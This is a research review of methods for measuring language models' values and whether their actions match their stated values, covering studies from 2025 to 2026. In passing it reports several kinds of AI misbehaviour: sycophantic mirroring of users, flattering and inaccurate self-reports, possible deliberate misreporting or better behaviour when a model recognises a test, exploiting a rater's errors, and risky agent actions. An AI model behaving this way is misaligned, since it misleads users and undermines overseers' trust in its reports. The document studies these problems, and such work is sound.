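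Ye and colleagues offer evidence that their longer list of values covers more than Schwartz's. Their method found at least six of its 123 values in each of 512 real conversations of kinds likely to involve values, while Schwartz's ten values were relevant to 93% of those conversations. But it found an average of 47.6 values per conversation, more than a third of the list, which suggests that it identifies values too readily. A value found in most conversations does little to distinguish one model from another.

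### Values in real conversations

*Values in the Wild* (Huang, Durmus and colleagues, 2025), the largest study of this kind, examined real users' conversations with Claude, the assistant made by the researchers' employer, Anthropic. The researchers took a random sample of 700,000 conversations from one week in February 2025 and kept the 308,210 in which the reply depended on judgement more than on facts. Most of those were with Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

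The study defines a value as any consideration about what is good or desirable that appears to influence a reply. This is much broader than Schwartz's definition and includes qualities of the work itself, such as clarity. To protect users' privacy, Claude read the conversations and labelled the values in them. For example, if a user complains that their job doesn't match their role, the label might be "personal agency" if Claude suggests reshaping the role, or "professional growth" if it suggests using the job to learn new skills.

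The labels covered 3,307 different values and averaged four per conversation. Huang and colleagues grouped the values under five headings: practical, epistemic (concerned with knowledge and reasoning), social, protective and personal. Practical and epistemic values made up more than half of all mentions.

| Value | Share of conversations |
|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 23.4% |
| Professionalism | 22.9% |
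| Transparency | 17.4% |
| Clarity | 16.6% |
| Thoroughness | 14.3% |

Huang and colleagues could match each of Schwartz's values to one in their list. But the most common values in that list concern doing a job well, which his inventories barely cover outside the achievement items. Huang and colleagues also doubt that researchers can learn anything useful about a model from its hedonism score.

The percentages measure how often Claude applied a label, not how often the quality was present. Claude was presumably trying to be helpful in far more than 23.4% of these conversations. Human reviewers judged that the labels fitted 98.8% of the time, but accepting a reasonable label is much easier than choosing the same one independently. A reviewer who accepts "personal agency" might have accepted "professional growth" as readily.

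### What a single profile leaves out

The values Claude expressed depended heavily on the task. "Healthy boundaries" was especially common in relationship advice, "historical accuracy" in discussions of controversial events, and "human agency" in conversations about the ethics of technology. Huang and colleagues measured these links by comparing each count with the count expected if values and tasks were unrelated. For historical accuracy, the difference was almost 25 standard errors. In a sample this large, that is clear evidence of a link but doesn't measure its strength.

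Claude also sometimes expressed the same values as the user. It did so in 20.1% of cases when it supported what the user wanted, and in 1.2% when it strongly resisted. Huang and colleagues leave open whether this mirroring is sensible responsiveness or flattery.

An average over conversations therefore depends on what users talk about as well as on the model. Suppose a model expresses empathy in 40% of conversations about relationships and in 2% of those about programming. If relationships make up a tenth of its conversations and programming the rest, empathy appears in 5.8% overall. If each makes up half, it appears in 21%. The model is the same in both cases, but a developer who compared the two averages would think it had become much warmer.

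Because the values a model expresses vary with the task, a fixed profile is the wrong summary for checking its behaviour. A developer would do better to compare models on the same tasks and state what each task calls for, such as more caution in medical advice than in fiction. The model may still have stable values. A doctor who is gentle with patients and blunt with colleagues may care about people's health in both cases, and transparency, helpfulness and thoroughness varied least across Claude's tasks.

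Averages also hide rare failures. Huang and colleagues found a few undesirable values, including "dominance" and "amorality", most of them in about 0.01% of conversations. That is around 30 conversations, too few to affect any profile. Examining them individually helped the team find possible jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training) and report them to Anthropic's safety staff. For an evaluation, those 30 conversations may be more useful than the averages. However, the method needs conversations with real users, so it can't replace testing before release.

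### People disagree about the values in a text

All measures based on labelled text assume that readers can tell which values a text expresses. *Whose Values?* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) tested how far readers agree. After completing a short training and passing a test on what the values mean, 1,079 Americans each rated 30 posts from the social network X. They scored how strongly each post reflected the 19 refined Schwartz values on a scale from 0 to 6.

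The participants still disagreed a great deal. In one post, an American football player thanked a childhood teacher. One participant saw dependability and caring in it, because the player remembered someone who had supported him, while another saw a story about success.

For each post, Epstein and colleagues ranked the 19 values by each reader's ratings, then correlated the rankings to measure agreement. They did the same for GPT-4o and two adapted versions of it.

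| Whose ratings of a post are compared | Average rank correlation |
|---|---|
| One person and GPT-4o without extra training | 0.165 |
| Two people | 0.201 |
| One person and the average of the other raters | 0.260 |
| One person and GPT-4o fine-tuned on posts that people agreed about | 0.294 |
| One person and the fine-tuned model adjusted to that person | 0.334 |

These correlations make agreement look worse than it is. Most posts express few values, so most ratings are 0. If one reader gives a 1 to caring, another gives a 1 to tolerance and both give 0 to everything else, they agree on 17 of the 19 ratings, but the correlation is about −0.06. If both give 0 to everything, they agree perfectly, but the correlation is undefined and the analysis leaves the post out. Epstein and colleagues therefore use the correlations only to compare raters with one another.

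The size of the disagreements is easier to interpret. On average, a person's rating of a value differed from the other raters' mean by 1.1 points on the seven-point scale. The gap was widest for caring and humility, at 1.6 points, followed by dependability at 1.5. Caring and dependability are the two halves of benevolence. Personal security had a gap of only 0.4, but people seldom saw it in the posts, so much of that agreement was on ratings of 0.

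Part of the disagreement comes from the readers' own priorities. For eight of the 19 values, including achievement and stimulation, how strongly a person held the value helped predict whether they saw it in a post. Epstein and colleagues suggest that people project their values onto what they read. The same text may therefore yield a different value profile when different annotators label it.

These were social media posts, which are often short and lack context. People might agree more about a chatbot's full reply to a clear question. They would still disagree about whether helping a parent track a daughter's phone is caring, because that disagreement does not come from missing context.

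### Using a language model as the rater

The most obvious reason to use a model is to save human labor. In Epstein and colleagues' study, each participant took about an hour to rate 30 posts and complete the other tasks. At that pace, people would need more than 10,000 hours to read the conversations in Huang and colleagues' study once. Users might also reasonably object to strangers reading their conversations. A model can also apply the same instructions to every text, whereas a group of annotators will interpret the texts in many different ways.

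A model's accuracy depends on how researchers prepare it. Before fine-tuning, GPT-4o agreed with people less than they agreed with one another. After fine-tuning on 600 posts on which raters agreed closely, it matched individuals about as well as the average rating of eight or more people did. Its ratings were also closer to the consensus than a typical person's, with an average error of 0.76 points compared with 1.1. It tends to give the common reading because it learned from averages, in which individual quirks largely cancel out, so its lower error doesn't mean that it understands values better than a person.

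The common reading may be what a developer wants for a product with many users, but it hides disagreement, as an average value profile does. Epstein and colleagues' last model avoids this by using each person's answers to 25 calibration questions to predict how that person would rate a post. Researchers could use the same approach to report how different groups would read a model's replies, instead of one score.

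Model raters can also make systematic errors, which larger samples cannot fix. If a model wrongly labels formal language as professionalism, it will do so in all 308,210 conversations. The risk is greater when the rater and the model it rates come from the same developer. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that Claude may be inclined to find helpfulness because its own training emphasised it, but add that it may also be better at recognising the principles behind Claude's replies. Checking a sample with another company's model would show how much the results depend on the rater. If developers then train a model on the rater's scores, the model can learn to exploit any such error.

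Comparing two replies to the same request is probably safer than scoring each one separately. *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression* (2025) has GPT-4o-mini judge which of two replies better expresses a given value, or whether they tie. Its instructions are to look at intentions and actions, since a model can claim to care about something without acting on it. If the rater overestimates professionalism equally in both replies, the error cancels, but it doesn't when the replies differ in style, as they may if one comes from a newer model trained to sound warmer. In that case people need to read some of the replies themselves, with enough readers to show where they disagree.

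## Whether models act on the values they state

A high benevolence score is useful to a developer only if the model also tends to act benevolently. Researchers test this by comparing two profiles of the same model, one based on what it states about values and the other on what it chooses. In most studies the model picks an option in a described situation, though in a few it has to write something or carry out a task.

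### Statements and actions in 132 settings

*Mind the Value-Action Gap* (Shen, Clark and Mitra, 2025) used a list of 56 Schwartz values like the one in the ValueCompass study. It combined 12 countries with 11 topics, such as work, religion and health, to make 132 settings. For each value in each setting, a language model wrote one action that supports the value and one that goes against it, for a total of 14,784 actions.

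Seven models then did two separate tasks. In the first, a model had to imagine it came from a country such as India and state how strongly it agreed with a value in a context such as work. In the second, it chose between the two actions. The researchers used eight versions of each prompt, shuffled the order of the actions and averaged the answers. In one mismatch, a model rejected social power as a value at work in India but chose to make decisions for the team and hold everyone to deadlines.

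The main measure is the F1 score, which uses the same coding as in ValueCompass and so reflects only how well the rejections match. This table shows both the F1 score and the raw number of mismatches among the 7,392 pairs of answers.

| Model | F1 | Stated support, chose against | Stated opposition, chose in favour | All mismatches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.56 | 415 | 729 | 15.5% |
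| DeepSeek-R1 (70B version) | 0.51 | 789 | 413 | 16.3% |
| GPT-4o | 0.49 | 626 | 427 | 14.2% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.46 | 497 | 695 | 16.1% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.43 | 802 | 284 | 14.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.41 | 903 | 203 | 15.0% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.18 | 36 | 1,385 | 19.2% |

The two measures rank the models differently. GPT-4o has the fewest mismatches but only the third-best F1 score, and Claude Sonnet 4 has fewer mismatches than GPT-4o-mini but a much lower F1. The raw percentages overstate the models' consistency, because models support most values in both tasks. Two unrelated sets of answers that each favoured the value 80% of the time would match in 68% of cases. The F1 scores look worse than they are for the same reason. Shen and colleagues estimate that random answers would score about 0.3, so every model except GPT-3.5 Turbo does better than chance.

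The direction of the mismatches is more informative than either total. GPT-3.5 Turbo almost never chose the action that went against a value, even when it had just rejected that value, so it was probably picking whichever action sounded more positive. Claude Sonnet 4, by contrast, endorsed many values in general but then declined the actions meant to express them.

Declining such an action can be reasonable. In one example from the United States, a model endorsed loyalty but chose to criticise members of its religious group openly when it disagreed with them, instead of supporting them in every instance. Many loyal people would do the same. The labels also contain errors. When 27 people from the relevant countries checked a sample of 90 actions, they judged that 88% reflected the intended stance. If roughly one action in eight is mislabelled, that alone could explain much of a 15% mismatch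 rate.

The scores also vary by country. Llama 3.3 scored 0.52 for France and 0.30 for Uganda. The models answered as people from those countries, so the difference may come from how much the models have learned about life in each place. One of the researchers also checked roughly 7,100 mismatches from six models for possible harms, mostly discrimination, and flagged 480. In that researcher's judgement, then, most of the mismatches were harmless.

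### Everyday dilemmas

In *Knowing But Not Doing*, Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026) measured models' stated values with a standard inventory and their choices with real problems. They took 3,000 Reddit posts in which people ask for advice about careers, money, education, relationships or ethics. For each post, GPT-4o and Qwen 2.5 each wrote ten actions, one for every Schwartz value. The researchers divided these 20 actions into five questions with four options each, making 15,000 questions in total.

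In one post, a mother is upset that her ex-partner will take their three-year-old to his new girlfriend's house to play on a bouncy castle. The options include insisting on being consulted in future, proposing a meeting to revisit the parents' agreement, and focusing on how much the boy will enjoy himself. Choosing an option counts as a vote for the value behind it.

Ten models answered these questions and the PVQ-40. Fifty-five Americans also answered both, with each person receiving a sample of about 110 questions. The researchers kept the 47 people who passed enough attention checks. The correlation between the questionnaire profile and the profile of choices was 0.32 for the models and 0.41 for the people.

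Each of these correlations rests on ten points, one for each value. The usual 95% interval around 0.32 runs from about −0.4 to 0.8, and the interval around 0.41 is similar. The data are therefore compatible with either no relationship or a strong one, and they cannot show that people are more consistent than models. Psychologists report a different kind of correlation between values and behaviour, which compares many people on a single value.

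The models' choices correlated almost perfectly, at 0.99 to 1.00 for every pair, while correlations between individual people ranged from −0.79 to 0.98. Huang and colleagues conclude that training has given models from American and Chinese companies the same values. But part of the contrast between models and people comes from the amount of data. The researchers designed the human questionnaire to measure how often a person chooses each value to within 15 percentage points. By the same calculation, the margin for a model that answers all 15,000 questions is about one point. People also gave the same answer only 69% of the time when a question was repeated, so some of the variation among them is noise.

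Differences in the quality of the options could also explain the agreement. When a model writes an action to express power, the action tends to be high-handed, such as a parent using their position to insist. Its action for a gentler value may be better advice. Respondents who pick the most sensible option would then all get the same profile, whatever they value. The average person's choices also correlated at 0.99 with the models', as one would expect if most people thought some options were better than others. Asking a separate group to rate the options as advice, without mentioning values, would show how much of the agreement this explains.

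The questions could also set values against each other more deliberately. *Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts* (2026) builds its dilemmas from 12 pairs of values on opposite sides of Schwartz's circle, where serving one value should mean compromising the other.

Even with a perfect set of options, choosing an answer is different from acting on it. The model that recommends a meeting does not have to face the ex-partner, and nothing happens whichever option it picks. It may also apply different priorities when advising a stranger than when making decisions about its own task.

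### Recognising a value and holding it

Huang and colleagues then gave four of the models a value and asked them to pick the option that best reflects it. The models were right 88.7% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Two experts with doctoral-level training scored 91.3% on a sample of 50 questions. The models therefore understand these options about as well as the experts do, so misunderstanding the labels can't explain much of the gap between the models' two profiles.

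In a second version, the researchers told the models to answer as a person who strongly holds the value. Accuracy fell in all four models. It fell most in Gemini 2.5 Pro, by 3.9 percentage points on average and 6.6 for achievement. Huang and colleagues call this "role-play resistance" and see it as a further sign that models know values without acting on them.

The effect is small and has a simpler explanation. Someone who values achievement highly will not choose the achievement option in every situation, especially in a family quarrel, so a model that plays this person well should score lower than one that matches options to labels. The researchers report larger falls, of up to 10%, when they count only the questions a model answered correctly in the first version. But that selection guarantees a fall whenever answers vary at all, because a model cannot improve on questions it has already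 got right.

### How models can match people and still differ from them

On the PVQ-40, the models' average profile correlated at 0.91 with that of the 47 people. In the study of 106 models, most fell outside the human range across countries. Both results can be true because a correlation doesn't measure how large the differences between values are. These invented centred scores illustrate this.

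| Value | People | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Benevolence | 0.8 | 1.6 |
| Self-direction | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Security | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Tradition | −0.5 | −1.0 |
| Power | −0.9 | −1.8 |

The model's scores are exactly twice the people's, so the correlation is 1, but the distance between the profiles is 1.4, a large gap on a six-point scale. Adding the same amount to all of the model's raw scores would also leave the correlation unchanged. Huang and colleagues report that the models did give higher scores overall, and that models and people occupy separate regions when plotted together.

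The instruments also differ, since the 106-model study used converted World Values Survey answers and did not centre the scores. A correlation of 0.91 is also less informative than it seems, because human groups rank values in much the same order. The 47 Americans' profile correlated at only 0.79 with the published one from the 49 cultural groups. With only ten values, the difference between these correlations is not clear evidence that the Americans resemble language models more than they resemble other people.

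### When the model may answer "it depends"

Both studies so far forced the model to choose. In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) examined what happens without that restriction. They used 16 values, including truthfulness, privacy and creativity, drawn from the principles that Anthropic and OpenAI publish for their models. To find how models rank these values when asked directly, they asked 24 models which of two values matters more. To find the ranking shown by the models' choices, they used 3,000 dilemmas from an existing collection. Claude had written these dilemmas by expanding short questions, such as whether to lie to save a sick child.

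When the models had to pick a side both in stating their values and in resolving dilemmas, the agreement between the two value rankings varied widely. For Llama 3.1 405B, the rank correlation was about 0.2. It rose to about 0.7 when the researchers let models answer "equal preference" or "depends" when stating their values, and left those answers out of the ranking. When the researchers allowed neutral answers in the dilemmas as well, the correlation fell to near zero or below for many models.

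The model was the same each time, so none of these numbers is the definitive measure of the gap between its stated values and its choices. The rise to 0.7 makes sense if many of the forced answers are random. Removing those would leave the comparisons on which the model has a clear preference, and these match its choices in the dilemmas better. But few comparisons may remain, because the models gave neutral answers to between 48% and 100% of the questions about stated values. Sixteen values make 120 pairs, so a model that is neutral on 90% of them leaves only 12 pairs from which to rank all 16 values.

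When a model is asked which of two values matters more, a neutral answer is often the best one. For example, whether privacy matters more than protecting someone depends on what the secret is and who is in danger. Studies that need a complete ranking have to discard neutral answers and sometimes exclude a model entirely. *Alignment Revisited* (2025), an early comparison of stated and revealed preferences, excluded Claude from its main analysis because the model stayed neutral too often.

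Mahajan and colleagues also tried to close the gap by adding each model's stated ranking to its instructions before presenting the dilemmas. This did not reliably help, and it made the Claude models' choices less consistent with their rankings. So the gap is not merely due to a model lacking access to its earlier statements. A list of 16 ranked words may be poor guidance for a dilemma because it doesn't specify which action serves which value.

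### Asking a model to predict its own behaviour

Value inventories ask indirectly what a respondent tends to do, whereas Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, asked models directly. They first measured how often 12 models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5, behaved in particular ways in nine existing tests of bias, lying, tool misuse and similar behaviour. One test measured, for each school or university subject, how often a model gives up a correct answer when the user objects. Blandfort and Pawar then asked each model to predict its own rates and correlated the predictions with the measurements.

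A model might predict its own behaviour correctly because it knows how AI assistants usually behave, without knowing anything about itself. To test for this, they added comparisons that earlier studies lacked. They asked the model the same questions about "capable AI agents in general", and also tried predicting each model's behaviour from the other models' behaviour.

| Basis for predicting a model's behaviour | Average correlation |
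|---|---|
| Its answers about itself, from a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The same, framed as a conflict between its stated values | 0.09 |
| Its answers about AI agents in general, from a description | 0.16 |
| Its answers about itself, after seeing the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| Its answers about AI agents in general, after seeing the questions | 0.28 |
| Other models' answers about themselves, after seeing the questions | 0.35 |
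| Other models' measured behaviour | 0.53 |

A model's description of itself predicted its behaviour less well than other models' descriptions of themselves did. Larger models' self-descriptions were no more predictive than smaller models', although the margin of error leaves room for a small improvement. On some tests, models differed so little that there was little model-specific behaviour to predict. On others, especially those in which an agent has to follow a company's policies, most of the variation was specific to the model, but the self-descriptions still did not predict it.

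Asking about the model itself, rather than AI agents in general, did have one consistent effect, which was to lower the predicted rate by 15 percentage points where a high rate is harmful. *Do Large Language Models Walk Their Talk?* (2025) found a similar bias in 24 models, which rated their own altruism on a 15-item scale and then made forced choices between two options. Three-quarters of the models significantly overestimated how altruistic they would be.

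These results weaken the case for questionnaires, but they do not rule out every use. The correlations measure whether a model's answers identify the situations in which it misbehaves more. A developer comparing two models wants to know whether the one that claims to care more about honesty lies less, and a bias shared by all models would not affect that comparison. Blandfort and Pawar did not test whether such comparisons hold, and with 12 models the answer would be uncertain anyway.

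### Rankings inferred from trade-offs

If models describe themselves badly, a researcher can skip the description and infer their values from choices. Hua, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Brief explorations in LLM value rankings*, did this with 43,960 requests from an existing dataset, each written so that a reply could express one of two values. The 3,302 values came from the study of Claude's real conversations. An automatic grader scored how much each value appeared in the reply, and the researchers treated the result as a contest between the two. They then fitted a Bradley–Terry model, which is also the basis of chess ratings. Leaving aside a correction for requests that favour one side,

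chance that A beats B = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(strength of B − strength of A))

The strengths come from all the contests together, so they can predict the outcomes of pairs the model has not faced. On held-out requests, the predictions were right 88.1% of the time for Grok 4, 85.6% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 62.4% for o4-mini, compared with 50% for guessing. Some models evidently have much steadier priorities than others, at least in requests of this kind.

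The rankings predicted behaviour less well in longer conversations run by an automated auditor. They predicted which of two values a model would favour better than chance, but not consistently for every model. The test used only 20 pairs, chosen because the ranking predicted a large difference. Grok 4, for example, rated "dramatic craft" 7.10 points above "narrative restraint", which corresponds to a near-certain preference for the higher-ranked value, while the 1.73-point gap in GPT-4.1-mini corresponds to a probability of about 85%.

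When Hua and colleagues rewrote borderline requests to appeal to values that a model ranks highly, however, the model was generally no more willing to comply. They suggest that training has given models something like firm rules about refusing, which override their other priorities. The experiment was small, with ten handwritten requests and some that Claude generated. If they are right, a value profile is least informative about refusals, the behaviour that matters most in a safety evaluation.

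### Preferences that do not affect effort

A preference might guide a model's choices without making the model work harder. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) asked seven models to choose between pairs of outcomes, such as saving lives in different countries or adopting different policies. The rankings they fitted to these choices predicted new choices 94% of the time.

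They then gave the models writing tasks presented as a competition and promised that a sponsor would fund an outcome if the model's entry won. The task stayed the same, but the outcome was one the model had ranked either high or low. Three other language models judged the two texts without knowing which outcome each was written for.

| What differed between the two prompts | How often the judges preferred the first |
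|---|---|
| An outcome the model ranks high, against one it ranks low | 51.2% |
| An instruction to make a strong effort, against none | 76.8% |
| "World-class" writer, against "skilled" writer | 61.2% |
| A harmful outcome, against no outcome | 40.5% |

The models could write better when told to, so neither a lack of ability nor judges who miss differences in quality explains the first result. The study separates a preference from instruction-following more clearly than any other discussed here. *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?* (Slama, Souly and colleagues, 2026), from the UK AI Security Institute, fits the same pattern. According to Zhou and Ackerman's summary, the models' preferences showed up in their advice about donations and in what they refused, but had mixed or no effects on how well they did their tasks.

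This is partly reassuring for a developer, because an assistant ought to translate a document equally well whichever country benefits. It also doesn't show that the stated preferences are empty, since a model may treat the promised funding as a fiction. The harmful outcomes did lower the quality of the work, so models don't ignore consequences altogether. However, training had probably taught all of the models to avoid those outcomes, which were not taken from each model's own ranking.

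### Agents on longer tasks

A model comes closest to enacting a value when it works as an agent, using tools and reacting to the results as it carries out a task. *Agent-ValueBench* (Dong, Feng and colleagues, 2026) presents 394 simulated environments and 4,335 tasks in which two values conflict, though the task description does not mention the conflict. For every task, the researchers prepared two reference solutions, one leaning towards each value, and a language model scored the agent's steps against a checklist for each value. The value pairs came from 28 psychological inventories, including the PVQ-40.

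On tasks built from the PVQ-40, agents across 14 models scored highest for security (6.93), self-direction (6.80) and universalism (6.49). Benevolence, which models rank near the top when they fill in the questionnaire, came third from the bottom at 5.23, an apparently large gap between stated values and behavior. However, on tasks built from a different inventory, the same agents scored 7.54 for family loyalty and 6.84 for concern for others, both close to what Schwartz means by benevolence or universalism. The tasks written for a value probably affect its score as much as the agent's priorities do.

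Dong and colleagues also compared models acting as agents with the same models answering multiple-choice versions of the same tasks, and reported clearly different profiles. This difference supports the objection that picking an option is a poor substitute for acting, though neither the agents' actions nor the multiple-choice answers are stated values.

The profiles shifted again when the researchers changed the harness, the software that gives a model its tools and standing instructions. Conformity ranked seventh of ten for Claude Sonnet 4.6 in a basic harness and second in one called OpenClaw. The same harness could also shift two models' profiles in opposite directions. A developer who tests a model in one harness therefore can't assume its profile will hold in another.

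It is unclear how far such scores measure values. An agent that checks a record before deleting it gets credit for security, but checking is also part of doing the task well. An agent that skips the check may be careless or may have lost track of the task. *Represented but Not Used* (2026) examined the internal activity of agents in planning tasks and found that they can represent which action has the better expected payoff and still take a worse one. "Value" in that paper means payoff, not a moral value such as benevolence, but the same failure in a moral task would look just like a gap between values and actions.

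*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) tries to separate a model's preferences from how precisely it acts on them by estimating both. Before playing three games that set private gain against the common good, models expressed concern for others and the environment. Their choices in the games favoured their own payoff more than these stated preferences predicted. This is some evidence of a gap between stated values and actions that imprecise play does not fully explain, although games also encourage players to try to win.

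Instruction-following is just as hard to rule out. Dong and colleagues gave agents a target order for five moral values. When the order was placed in the harness as a "skill", agents put an average of 3.7 values in exactly the right position, using the best harness for each agent. When it was given in a prompt, they averaged 1.3. If a file can rearrange an agent's priorities, the agent may also have been following other instructions in its harness. A stricter test would use the same harness throughout, first telling the agent to carry out each of the two solutions to confirm that it can, then letting it choose between them.

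*The Shadow Self* (2026) looked for harmful actions rather than value profiles. Even the best of 21 agents took a risky action in 10.7% of cases, but the riskiest fifth of the scenarios accounted for 63% of all such actions. The study helps identify which situations are dangerous, but it cannot show whether the agents were violating their stated values, because it has no statements of their values to compare with their actions.

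### Three explanations of the gap

Poor instruments could produce a gap between stated values and choices even if the respondent were consistent. Much of the evidence fits this explanation. The correlation for one model rose from 0.2 to 0.7 when it could decline to answer, and a fair number of scenario labels are wrong. In Huang and colleagues' study, changing the wording of the prompt shifted PVQ-40 scores by 9.3% but choices by only 2.5%. People also showed a similar gap on the same materials. But better questions have not closed the gap between what models predict they will do and what they do. Their predictions were repeatable, yet the correlation reached only 0.24 even when they saw the exact test questions.

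A model's priorities may also depend on the situation, in which case a general questionnaire and a particular task would disagree even if both were accurate. The effects of harnesses suggest this. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* also supports it, having found a pattern in the internal activity of two models that tracks which tasks they prefer as their prompt and persona change. However, any mismatch can be attributed to context after the fact, so this explanation is useful only if a model's choices in one kind of situation predict its other choices in the same kind. They did for Grok 4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet but hardly did for o4-mini, whose priorities may be weak rather than dependent on context.

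The remaining possibility is that the model is only repeating what it has learned a good assistant says about itself. This explanation fits the self-prediction results best, since the models' answers were flattering and described other models about as well as themselves. Longer reasoning does not seem to make models act on their stated values. *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* (2026) tested models on 4,941 scenarios and found that their dialogue still departed from those values when they reasoned explicitly first. Checking and rewriting the finished dialogue worked better than intervening in the reasoning.

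A model's self-report can be superficial without being insincere, since an insincere model would have to know how it behaves and report something else. In one of Blandfort and Pawar's tests, models denied harmful behaviour both for themselves and for any other model the question named, and gave more realistic answers only about AI agents in general. This looks more like a trained reluctance to accuse any particular model than an attempt to hide something. However, the experiments could not fully rule out deliberate misreporting, and a model that recognised the test could have behaved better than usual.

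All three explanations are probably true to some extent. For questionnaires, superficial statements are the most serious problem, because a generic answer would not be informative about the particular model even if the items were clearer or the setting more relevant. A developer can check for this with little effort by giving the model the inventory twice, once about itself and once about AI assistants in general. If the two profiles match, the first probably adds little information about this model.

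## What happens when models are trained on value surveys

Training a model on survey answers will almost certainly change its survey answers. It is harder to establish transfer, meaning that the model also judges or acts differently. Nie, Mai and colleagues ran the most direct test in *From Value Conditioning to Behavioral Shift* (2025, revised 2026). They trained models only to rate value statements, then looked for changes in the models' moral judgments and in how they played games.

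### Lowering one value at a time

The prompts use 594 first-person statements, each expressing one of Schwartz's ten values. One achievement statement describes being eager to set high standards and working hard to meet them. The model rates each statement from 1 to 6, for example by how much it motivates the model's actions. The task is similar to a Schwartz inventory, although the statements are not taken from one. Combining the statements with several wordings of the rating question produced about 16,000 prompts.

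Each model first rated every statement, and its most common rating for each became the baseline. To lower security, for example, the researchers changed the rating of every security statement to 1, kept the baseline ratings for the other nine values, and fine-tuned the model on the result. They repeated this for each of the ten values in three small models, Falcon3 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B. They also trained a control version of each model on the unchanged baseline ratings, to separate the effects of lowering a value from those of practising the questionnaire.

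Ratings of new statements expressing the target value fell by an average of 2.26 points in Falcon3, 2.39 in Llama 3.1 and 2.57 in Qwen3. Ratings of the other values changed by 0.31, 0.56 and 0.18 points, respectively. The models had therefore learned to recognise the target value instead of memorising answers. But the new statements used the same question formats as the old ones, so these results are not evidence of transfer beyond those formats.

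### From ratings to moral judgments

To test for transfer, Nie and colleagues used 2,902 posts from the Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. GPT-4o named each post's central value and predicted the verdicts of someone who cares a lot about that value and someone who cares little. In one post, a person who has just got out of debt refuses to lend a friend a large sum. According to the label, people who value security highly will side with the poster, and people who don't will think the friend's need should come first. Two people rated how reasonable 290 of the labels were on a five-point scale. The average was 4.10 for the choice of value and 4.38 for the predicted verdicts.

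The models chose between three verdicts: the poster is in the wrong, the poster is not in the wrong, or neutral. The researchers compared the probability of each verdict in the trained model and the control version. After training that lowers a value, the expected verdict is that of someone who cares little about it, and the disfavoured verdict is that of someone who cares a lot. The remaining verdict counts as a middle position and earns half credit:

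Probability Gain = change in expected verdict + 0.5 × change in middle verdict − change in disfavoured verdict

Suppose the disfavoured verdict falls from 0.60 to 0.45, the middle one rises from 0.10 to 0.15 and the expected one rises from 0.30 to 0.40. The gain is 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.05 + 0.15 = 0.275, or 27.5%.

These percentages look larger than the changes behind them. Probability that moves straight from the disfavoured verdict to the expected one counts twice, so a gain of 18.5% can mean that only about nine percentage points of probability moved. The figure does not mean that the model changed its verdict on 18.5% of the posts.

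Across the seven values with enough posts, the average gain was 5.08% in Falcon3, 10.58% in Llama 3.1 and 18.50% in Qwen3. This table shows the results for each value alongside the fall in survey ratings.

| Value | Falcon3: fall in rating | Gain (%) | Llama 3.1: fall in rating | Gain (%) | Qwen3: fall in rating | Gain (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-direction | 1.84 | 12.51 | 2.37 | 25.62 | 2.96 | 8.72 |
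| Achievement | 3.02 | 13.66 | 3.30 | 19.21 | 2.60 | 39.58 |
| Power | 1.50 | −0.87 | 1.57 | 7.43 | 1.86 | 5.35 |
| Security | 2.76 | 10.64 | 3.07 | 12.35 | 2.99 | 60.66 |
| Conformity | 2.32 | −3.58 | 1.88 | −2.39 | 3.13 | −3.04 |
| Benevolence | 2.58 | 3.48 | 3.57 | 9.04 | 3.53 | 13.98 |
| Universalism | 3.22 | 3.62 | 2.66 | 8.17 | 3.32 | 14.55 |

Five of the seven values transferred in all three models, which is good evidence that training a model to rate statements can affect more than its ratings. Qwen3's lead comes almost entirely from security. Without that value, its average gain would be 9.5%, slightly below Llama 3.1's 10.2%.

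The size of the fall in ratings poorly predicts the size of the gain. Across the seven values, the two correlate at 0.30 in Falcon3, 0.36 in Llama 3.1 and 0.01 in Qwen3. Seven values are too few to estimate these correlations precisely, but a developer could not have predicted from Qwen3's ratings that its judgments would shift so much more on security than on universalism.

Some of the gains may have occurred because the model became harsher in general. In the loan example, lowering security should make the model more likely to blame the poster. If most security posts follow this pattern, general harshness would also produce a gain. The control version does not rule this out, because it never learned to give a whole group of statements the lowest rating. Testing the security-trained model on posts about other values would show whether its verdicts had changed there too.

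Nie and colleagues also tried two other methods on the same statements. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a model on pairs of texts so that it becomes more likely to produce the preferred one. Activation steering adds a fixed pattern to the model's internal activity while it generates text, without changing its parameters. Average gains ranged from −3.59% to 1.13% with DPO and from −0.75% to 1.18% with two versions of steering. Training on ratings clearly worked better here, but both alternatives relied on opposing statements that a language model had written, and the quality of those statements may partly explain the poor results.

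### Why conformity did not follow

Conformity was the clearest failure. Ratings fell by between 1.88 and 3.13 points, but judgments moved slightly in the wrong direction in all three models. Giving the middle verdict no credit reverses the result in Falcon3, from −3.58% to 1.69%. Together, the figures imply that the middle verdict became about ten percentage points less likely and that its probability was split fairly evenly between the other two. In Llama 3.1 and Qwen3, the result stays below zero with or without credit for the middle verdict.

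Nie and colleagues suspected the wording of the statements. About 75% of the conformity statements contained words of restraint, such as "follow", "obey" or "rules", and 20% contained words of action, such as "choose" or "pursue". Among the statements for values outside the conservation group, fewer than 19% contained words of restraint and about half contained words of action.

The researchers had GPT-4o rewrite the conformity statements to be more active while keeping the same value. They also made the statements less active for three values that had transferred well. For example, a self-direction statement that setting one's own goals motivates one to excel became a statement that clear personal goals are important. They then repeated the training and the Reddit test. These are some of the gains before and after the rewriting.

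| Value | New wording | Falcon3 | Llama 3.1 | Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conformity | More active | −3.58 → 3.55 | −2.39 → 2.81 | −3.04 → 2.03 |
| Benevolence | Less active | 3.48 → −0.57 | 9.04 → 1.32 | 13.98 → 10.36 |
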